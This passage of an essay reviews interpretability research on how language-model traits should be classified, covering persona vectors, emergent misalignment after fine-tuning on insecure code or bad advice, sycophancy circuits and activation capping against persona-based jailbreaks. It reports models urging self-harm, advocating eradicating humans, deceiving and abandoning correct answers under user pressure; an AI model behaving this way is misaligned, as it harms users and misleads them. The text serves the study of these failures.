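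This is a sensible way to choose between mappings, but it makes mechanisms less independent of behaviour. If researchers decide which algorithm a model uses by asking which one best predicts its responses, a defender of the dispositional answer can say that the responses are what matter. The mechanist can reply that Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a system will change with further training, which a pattern of responses to users doesn't include.

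### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a network may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of what a single circuit computed. They also found that more than one algorithm could pass a causal test on the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it. They suggest that having several explanations may not matter to someone who wants only to predict and control a network.

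If two algorithms fit model A equally well and only one of them fits model B, the evidence doesn't settle whether A and B share a mechanism. This matters more to someone who classifies traits by mechanism, because dividing traits wherever mechanisms differ assumes that each model has a definite mechanism at the chosen level of detail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a single ideal explanation of a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at every layer, not just its outputs. That would eliminate many of the rival circuits. But this standard is hard to meet when comparing networks, because two separately trained networks have different activations even if they do much the same thing. To call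 their mechanisms the same, a researcher would need a way to translate between the activations, and would again have to decide which translations to allow.

For large models, researchers don't have complete accounts of the mechanisms to compare. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. His team is turning from that goal to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

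Partial accounts can show that two mechanisms differ. If copying in the retrieved answer from a neutral run changes A's reply but not B's, the models differ at that level of detail, whatever else is going on inside them. It is harder to show that two mechanisms are the same, because the untraced parts may differ. Finding one mechanism behind a trait in two large models therefore gives weaker grounds for lumping than finding a clear difference gives for splitting.

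## Many behaviours, one direction: persona vectors and emergent misalignment

Researchers who can't trace a model's whole mechanism can still look for directions in its activations that affect how it behaves. Some directions seem to change a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations. If one direction causes a model to give harmful medical advice, make threats and praise dictators, someone who treats kinds with the same mechanism as a single kind might count all of these behaviours as one trait.

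Beckmann and Butlin organise this research around three hypotheses:

- Gateway features: a single direction can shape a model's behaviour in most or all contexts.
- Persona space: such directions together form a space with few dimensions, and a model's position in it specifies its overall dispositions at the time.
- Persona regions: the space contains stable regions, each of which corresponds to a coherent character, or persona.

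### From a description to a vector

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues who traced sycophantic agreement), introduced a method for finding these directions. The method needs only a description of the trait. Researchers instruct a model to show the trait in one set of replies and suppress it in another. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets.

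They can then use the vector, like any other direction, to monitor the trait or steer the model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team extracted vectors for seven traits in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also tried optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The vectors predicted how a model's personality would shift after further training on narrow data, and steering could control those shifts. But several vectors moved together during that training, so the seven vectors may not measure separate things.

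*PERSONA* (2026) applies the method to the Big Five personality dimensions. A grader model scored replies from 0 to 100 for each trait, at different steering strengths α:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

Steering hardly raised dependability because the model already scored close to the maximum. Averages like these can also hide a lot of variation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering moved models towards the intended behaviour on average, but had the opposite effect in 29% to 43% of test cases.

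### Training on insecure code

The best evidence for gateway features comes from an accidental discovery. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin report harmful answers to 50% of evaluation questions, compared with 0% for a control model trained on secure code.

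Most later studies have used much the same test, which *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers ask a model eight open-ended questions many times, and a grader model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. When they trained on good advice from the same fields, at most 0.42% of the answers were misaligned.

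The rate depends heavily on the model and the data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate on the eight questions was 0.00, although broader tests detected more discrimination. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

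Training on harmless data can also produce emergent misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that 5.88% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences. Emergent misalignment has appeared in many models, but training on insecure code doesn't always cause it.

### One direction or several

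In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal explanation in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then steered the original model with each one and narrowed the list to the ten that best controlled misalignment.

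The most effective feature is called the "toxic persona" feature because it responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so it is an easy way for the model to fit new data containing such advice. But the persona also brings other behaviours, which appear in answers to unrelated questions.

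Soligo and colleagues (2025) found signs of a common direction in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the similarity between the models' misalignment directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction throughout one model cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. But all the models were versions of one released model, so this doesn't show that separately trained models would share a direction.

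The similarity also seems to depend on the format of the training data. Soligo's team had compared datasets written as advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extended the comparison to code:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
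| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, as intended.

Li and colleagues also found that the further a prompt's activations lay from those of the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a wholesale switch to an evil persona.

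Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. Different datasets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effects of any single feature.

Domingues and colleagues measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the largest possible increase. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B's average increase was 0.425 for deception but 0.011 for sycophancy. Someone who classifies traits by behaviour could therefore split "misalignment" into several traits without looking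 inside any model.

Beckmann and Butlin consider the gateway hypothesis well supported. There is good evidence that a single direction can change a model's behaviour on many unrelated questions. The evidence that it does so in "most or all contexts" is weaker, given what Li and colleagues found about distance. Their results for insecure code also count against the idea that a single direction underlies all emergent misalignment.

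Some related findings have been less robust. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw similarly rapid recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but it largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers in the training data similar in length. They also found that abrupt changes in the weights added by fine-tuning, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

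### A space with few dimensions

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how personas in general are arranged. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined each of five instructions with each of 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, discarded those that didn't fit the role, and averaged the activations from the rest.

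They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, although each model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

The leading component was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, near the models' default manner, and fantastical characters were at the other. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for the other roles. The remaining components were less consistent across models. The second ran roughly from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma.

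The 70% refers only to differences between the averages for each role. In ordinary conversations, the components of persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, and much of the rest probably reflects what the replies are about. A different list of roles might reveal more dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for this hypothesis promising but limited, since it comes from one study of fairly small models.

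Position along the axis does affect behaviour. In simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the assistant end without anyone asking them to play a role. Lu and colleagues countered this with activation capping, which sets a minimum score along the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the score and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and an activation scores 2, the formula adds 3*v* and brings the score up to 5. An activation that scores 8 stays as it is.

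In experiments on Qwen and Llama, prompts assigned the model a persona to try to obtain harmful answers. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

### Whether the space has regions

A space can have few dimensions and still have no internal boundaries. The third hypothesis is true only if a model tends to settle into certain regions and resists leaving them. Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about a region for the default assistant, because developers train models to behave that way. They also propose an "evil" region, citing the similar directions found by Soligo's team and a study in which models that had turned malicious during a conversation were hard to steer back.

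Lu and colleagues' data fit this picture less well. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on where it was before. If models were stuck in regions, their previous position should matter more.

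In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider information. A series of practical questions brought it back to the assistant's range, and it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs. This suggests that Qwen tends to return to the assistant persona and that the criminal persona does not persist as strongly.

Researchers could test for regions more directly by pushing a model's activations a short way in various directions, then stopping and continuing the conversation with neutral messages. If regions exist, the activations should return to where they were unless the push took them across a boundary, in which case they should settle somewhere else. For now, the region hypothesis is the least well supported of the three.

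### Whether a direction is a mechanism

A direction has no parts, so it can't be a mechanism. A model's position along it is more like a person's blood pressure, a quantity that many organs affect and respond to. At most, that position could be one element of a mechanism.

Most of the matched interlevel experiments support treating the toxic persona feature as an element of the mechanism. The feature is more active in misaligned models, adding it produces misalignment, and subtracting it reduces misalignment. But steering may push the feature outside its normal range. Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. When Vetter and colleagues did the same with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, 62% of the answers were misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. Steering may therefore have had effects that the feature doesn't have when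 the model runs normally.

A direction may also represent different things at different times. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin capped the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing its replies. The model's scores on the axis while it was reading the user's messages hardly changed. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading. If so, a low score doesn't always reflect the model's own persona.

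Even if a direction is a genuine element, it might be a switch for machinery that many personas share. Beckmann and Butlin think this is likely, partly because a network can represent more if its personas reuse the same circuits. They cite research on a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for phishing emails, but in the evil persona it is strongly active for phishing emails. The two personas seem to use the same system for ranking tasks, with different results.

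Being able to stop two behaviours with one intervention is a poor reason to treat them as the same behaviour. Turning off the electricity to a house stops both the lamp and the kettle, but lighting a room and boiling water are different activities. Similarly, one direction might enable both harmful medical advice and praise for dictators, while a separate circuit produces each.

Whether a mechanist should lump the behaviours together then depends on what the mechanism is supposed to explain. On Boyd's view of kinds, the relevant mechanism is whatever keeps a cluster of properties together. A switch could do that, since it would explain why a model that shows one of the behaviours tends to show the others, so a shared direction could support lumping. But if a trait's mechanism is what makes up the behaviour, as in Craver's constitutive explanations, the circuits after the switch matter too,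 and the shared direction could leave the question open.

### How the contrast can mislead

A direction might also be an artefact of how researchers extracted it. Subtracting one average from another captures every systematic difference between the two sets of replies. If the evil replies are also shorter and more theatrical, the vector will partly represent length and theatricality.

Averaging can also combine separate mechanisms. Suppose that half of a model's sycophantic replies differ from its honest ones by (4, 0) and the other half by (0, 4), because two different circuits produce them. The average difference is (2, 2), which matches neither. Both differences still have a dot product of 8 with this average, and steering with it would affect both circuits. A researcher who saw only the vector might conclude that sycophancy has one mechanism.

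*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that the method of extraction matters. It compares vectors extracted from descriptions, dialogues and narration. Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities below 0.5, but each could steer the model to some degree. In one model, Apertus-8B, the best vector for each type of test prompt was the one extracted from the same type of text, although the results varied widely between prompts.

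*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in open models, also found that the standard contrast missed some directions that other methods could recover, including one for evil behaviour. The audit cites *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which proves that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that different vectors can produce the same observed effects. A vector can therefore help control a trait without being the one the model uses.

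### Experiments that would decide

Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying how they extract a direction and by intervening on the layers that come after it. Take a direction that increases both harmful medical advice and talk of seeking power:

| What the direction might be | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An artefact of the contrast | Extract it again from replies matched for length, tone and format | The new direction is very different, and the old one works mainly on prompts like those it came from |
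| A switch for separate mechanisms | Turn it up, then ablate sets of later components | Some ablations stop only the medical advice and others stop only the talk of power |
| Part of one mechanism for both behaviours | The same ablations | Those that stop one behaviour also stop the other |
| A switch for machinery that all personas share | The same ablations in the default assistant | The assistant's ordinary replies change too |

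The results could be mixed, since two behaviours might share only some later components. Low similarity between two directions wouldn't rule out a shared mechanism, because both might feed into the same later circuit. Researchers could check by ablating that circuit and seeing whether both directions stop affecting the model's behaviour.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) begin to trace the misalignment direction to individual model components. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for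 all three versions.

They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the outputs of those heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
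| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one version to another, the transplants reproduced 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for harmful answers.

This is better evidence for lumping than a similarity between directions, because it identifies components and tests what they do. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and all three versions started from the same model and were trained on advice. Including a version trained on insecure code would be a harder test.

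The heads also come before the layer where Haseeb and Tahir measured the direction. The experiment therefore suggests that the same heads help to set the direction in all three versions, but it doesn't show which later components turn it into medical advice or talk of power. When Soligo's team removed the direction only from what fine-tuning had directly added to the model, 13% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.25% when they removed it everywhere. Later layers were apparently able to rebuild the direction from other changes, so a full account of the mechanism would have to include those layers.

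## One trait, several mechanisms: the case of sycophancy

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for a range of behaviours and defined it in different ways, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). Batzner and colleagues count five ways of measuring it, including describing the user as a PhD candidate and asking "Are you sure?" A single persona vector can make a model more sycophantic, which might suggest that all these behaviours share one mechanism. Several groups have now looked inside models to see whether they do.

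### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise with genuine agreement, in which the model agrees with a user who is right. They used nine datasets of simple arithmetic and factual claims, such as which country a city is in, and computed a direction for each behaviour at every layer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

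They then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

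These results are weaker evidence than they seem that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate mechanisms. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with every true claim in the test and almost no false ones. Steering it towards agreement in general could therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and steering it away could lower only genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered in just those ways, so a single agreement mechanism would have given much the same result.

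A harder set of questions, based on common misconceptions, allowed both rates to change. Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its replies and with true ones in 6.2%. Adding the sycophantic direction raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. This is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can vary separately, but the effects are small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment.

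The case for treating praise as separate is stronger, because steering towards praise could have changed either kind of agreement but hardly did in the two Qwen models. The test was artificial, though, because the model had to complete the words "you are" and a classifier judged whether the result was flattering.

A single sycophancy vector can still move both agreement and praise, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, because it averages over examples of both.

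### Stated opinions and bare doubt

Sycophantic agreement may itself have more than one mechanism. Chen and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying the outputs of four early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

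They repeated the experiment with other kinds of pressure and compared how much each early head mattered:

| What the user does | Correlation with the effects for a stated opinion | Heads shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a question without multiple choices | 0.85 | 8 |
| Names a wrong answer after the model has given the right one | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong answer without using any of its words | 0.86 | 8 |
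| Says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

Largely the same attention heads therefore carry a user's opinion however it is phrased, but the effect of a user expressing doubt without offering a rival answer depends on a substantially different set. Several heads in this second set encode the right answer just as the model abandons it, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. Replacing these heads' outputs with their earlier ones helps to restore the right answer, which shows that the heads contribute to the change, but the evidence that they do so by suppression is mainly what they encode.

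*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) had also looked for switches from correct to incorrect answers at the level of heads, by training classifiers on each head's activations and steering along the directions the classifiers found. These switches may not all be sycophancy. Batzner and colleagues point out that asking "Are you sure?" doesn't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness.

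### Three modes that read alike

Jain and colleagues divide sycophancy by apparent motive instead of by trigger, though they don't claim that a model has such motives. The three modes they propose are warm (agreeing to keep relations harmonious), ingratiating (agreeing to win approval) and conflict-avoidant (agreeing to escape the risks of disagreement).

Jain and colleagues generated 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking an employee to sign off on misleading figures. They used several prompts to have Gemma-2-9B-it respond to each one as a person with one of the three motives or as a balanced person. For each situation, they subtracted the balanced person's activations from those for each motive. The differences formed completely separate groups, and a linear classifier could identify the motive with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

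The replies were harder to tell apart than the activations. The paper's abstract reports 57.8% accuracy for a text-only classifier, which was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It had to choose between five conditions, so guessing would have given 20%: the three modes, the balanced person and a person instructed not to be sycophantic. It recognised 72.0% of the ingratiating replies, 48.6% of the warm ones and 18.7% of the conflict-avoidant ones. The ingratiating replies stood out by their flattery, so that mode does differ in behaviour. The comparison with the activations is uneven, because the linear classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples while GPT-4o-mini worked from a rubric. A classifier trained on the replies might do much better.

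Jain and colleagues also write in the abstract that the modes rely on "distinct attention circuitry", but their fourth finding is that the modes largely share a set of attention heads. Of the 96 heads they ablated, 26 mattered at least one and a half times as much for the warm mode as for the others. None was specific to the ingratiating or the conflict-avoidant mode. The three modes also share their strongest direction, which accounts for about 40% of the difference between their activations and the baseline. This evidence suggests that the modes have distinct representations but mostly shared mechanisms.

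### Why adding works and removing doesn't

Jain and colleagues tested whether a mode's directions are sufficient by adding eight of them to a run with the balanced prompt. A score of 1 means the directions reproduced the mode's full effect on behaviour. The average was 0.98 for the ingratiating mode, 0.86 for the warm mode and 0.40 for the conflict-avoidant mode. Only the ingratiating result was steady. The other two had standard deviations of about 2.3, and the conflict-avoidant average ranged from 0.12 to 1.53 depending on how many directions they added.

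To test whether the directions are necessary, they removed them and measured how far the probabilities of the next word shifted:

necessity = (*M* − *R*) / (*L* − *R*)

*M* is the shift after removing the mode's directions, *R* the shift after removing the same number of random directions, and *L* the shift after removing the layer's entire output. If *M* were 0.7, *R* 0.1 and *L* 10.1, the score would be 0.6 / 10, or 0.06. The actual scores were all below 0.07.

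Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy, but their method probably widens it. They removed the directions only at the last position in the text, so later heads could still retrieve information from the prompt that described the persona. The two scores are also measured against different standards. Wiping out a layer disrupts grammar and subject matter as well as sycophancy, so even a direction that sycophancy depended on might get a low necessity score.

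The evidence about stated opinions has the opposite gap. Replacing the outputs of four heads removed most of the sycophancy, so the model depends on what they carry. To show that their signal is also sufficient, researchers would have to copy it into a run where the user asks the same question without stating an opinion and see whether the model gives the wrong answer. In terms of matched interlevel experiments, Chen and colleagues have good results for blocking and Jain and colleagues have one good result for stimulation, but neither set alone identifies a complete mechanism.

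### Whether the prompts created the modes

All runs in a given mode began with the same persona description, such as that of an ingratiating person. The activations might therefore have differed between modes only because the model had read different instructions. Jain and colleagues tested this with 80 new scenarios that contained no persona. Twenty were neutral, and the others put the model under pressure meant to induce one of the modes. A new classifier, trained and tested on these scenarios, identified the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18.

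This rules out the persona prompts as the only source of the separation, but the text of the scenarios could still explain it. The warm scenarios featured a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, the ingratiating ones offered a social reward, and the conflict-avoidant ones involved someone hostile. A classifier could succeed by recognising the kind of situation, even if the model agreed in the same way in all three. Jain and colleagues concede that the separation may reflect regularities in the situations' wording.

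As a stricter test, Jain and colleagues applied a classifier trained on the persona runs to the new scenarios. At layer 18 its accuracy was 35%, against 33% for guessing. After they corrected for the overall shift that a persona prompt causes, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. The persona runs and the new scenarios therefore share something the classifier can detect, but it could still be subject matter, because the ingratiating persona prompt mentions recognition and belonging and the matching scenarios offer those same rewards.

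### Sycophancy and taking correction

Some of the mechanisms behind sycophantic agreement are also useful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a model adopts a user's false claim through the same process it uses for any new information, but gives the claim too much weight. In tests of four frontier models, a false claim swayed the models more when it came from an apparently reliable source than when the user stated it as a belief. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which counts against the idea that models agree mainly to win approval.

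Models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In half of these cases, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues searched two small open models for weights that supported giving way to users, while protecting weights that mattered for ordinary answers. They set 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero. Sycophantic agreement fell, even on new questions, phrasings and kinds of pressure, and general abilities hardly changed. But the models also became less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about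 a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore share only part of a mechanism.

The success of a single set of weights isn't strong evidence that opinions and doubt have a common mechanism. The examples used in the search were divided evenly between the two, so the 1,000 weights could include some that matter for opinions and others that matter for doubt. The same intervention had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of their moral views.

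### Triggers, origins and predictions

Under Craver's condition in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, separate mechanisms alone are not enough to split a kind. The condition also requires a difference in context (triggers and roles) or origin, or in both on the stricter reading.

Agreement and praise occur in different contexts, since a model can agree sycophantically only with a claim but can call someone brilliant for asking a question. Unlike false agreement, praise alone doesn't necessarily misinform the user. Opinions and doubt are different triggers by definition, and their relative effects vary between models. On questions that each model could answer reliably, doubt changed 38.6% of Llama's answers, 10.7% of Mistral-7B's and 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's. In Llama, doubt was slightly more effective than a simple stated opinion (32.8%), but in the other two models it was the least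 effective form of pressure.

Jain's three modes are less clearly distinct. Flattery suited the ingratiating mode best, but all three personas scored between 0.79 and 0.99 on a 0-to-1 sycophancy scale under every kind of pressure. The modes also don't have different origins in training, since one model produced all three on instruction.

Little is known about the origins of the other behaviours. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten most important opinion heads in Llama were already among the top ten in the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant. Further training more than doubled the strongest heads' average effect. The same comparison for the heads that respond to doubt would show whether they have a different history. Until someone establishes such a difference, no proposed split meets the stricter version of Craver's condition.

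Splitting should also improve predictions about new inputs. It probably does for opinions and doubt, because someone who knew only that Gemma gives way to stated opinions would overestimate how often asking "Are you sure?" changes its answer. Separate behavioural scores would correct that mistake without any knowledge of heads. Knowing the mechanism also lets us predict the effects of interventions. Ablating the opinion heads should protect a model from a user who merely hints at a wrong answer, but do less when the user only expresses doubt. For the three modes, the useful test would be whether a model's internal mode predicts its next reply better than the text of the conversation does.

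### The case for one trait

Someone who thinks sycophancy is a single behavioural kind can accept nearly all of these findings. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines every form of sycophancy as a reply that shifts towards a cue from the user in a way that reduces accuracy or independent judgement. It sorts replies into types only after they have met these conditions. The definition doesn't mention heads or directions, so finding several mechanisms doesn't refute it. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) likewise defends kinds whose realizers differ.

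The defender can also point to training as a shared pressure behind the different mechanisms. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that people, and the automated graders trained to imitate them, give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. Such ratings would reward praise and backing down as well as agreement. This is a reason to expect new forms of sycophancy that nobody has yet traced, and the category "sycophancy" supports that prediction.

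The overlap with useful updating gives the defender a further argument. Someone who groups behaviours by shared mechanism has some reason to put deferring to a mistaken user in the same category as accepting a correction from a textbook, though only the first is a fault. It is sycophantic because the model gives the user's word more weight than the evidence for it deserves, and nobody can discover that by examining the model's parameters alone.

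Splitting traits by mechanism also has no obvious stopping point. Sycophantic responses to opinions stated in different formats share eight of their ten most important heads, while responses to opinions and to doubt share four. Anyone who treats the latter as two traits because they share only four heads has to explain why sharing eight is enough to count as one trait.

These arguments show that sycophancy is a legitimate category, but not that it is a single trait. A trait has to reappear across different tests, and the defender's explanation implies that models with more of one form should tend to have more of the others. The three models' responses to doubt don't fit that expectation well, though three models are too few to settle the matter. One intervention also failed to reduce agreement and praise together, so it is risky to infer one from the other.

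### How far to split

The evidence supports treating sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as two traits. They have different triggers and effects, and researchers can change one with little effect on the other. Giving way to opinions and giving way to doubt are probably distinct too, but confirming this would require testing more models, including some larger than the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models that Chen and colleagues studied. There isn't yet a good case for dividing agreement into warm, ingratiating and conflict-avoidant traits. "Sycophancy" can remain the general name, as long as nobody treats a low score on one of these traits as a low score on all of them.

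In each accepted split, both the behaviour and the mechanism differ. The internal evidence strengthens distinctions that careful behavioural testing could also reveal, much as H.M.'s case did for memory. It doesn't show that a difference in mechanism alone is enough to split a trait. If models A and B respond alike in every situation, these experiments give no reason to say that one has a trait the other lacks.

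## Whether a trait's mechanism survives retraining or a change of model

Developers often retrain a model or replace it with a new one. Suppose that model A's successor gives way to users just as often as A did, and in the same situations. On the dispositional answer, it has A's trait. On the mechanistic answer, it has the trait only if the mechanism has persisted too. Three different findings can look like evidence that a mechanism has persisted:

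| Finding | What the two models have in common | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same components | The same attention heads or connections matter for the behaviour | What those components do |
| Same algorithm | Components do the same jobs in the same order | Which components do them |
| Transferable direction | A direction from one model also works in the other | The circuits that set the direction and respond to it |

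### Fine-tuning one model

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared how Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects. Each model reads a description of which object is in each of seven boxes, then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. Together, the groups locate the correct object in the text, pass its position along, and retrieve the object.

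They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned versions. They replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages, so that only the circuit's output could vary with the question. They divided the circuit's accuracy by the full model's, a ratio called faithfulness.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (none) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
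| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

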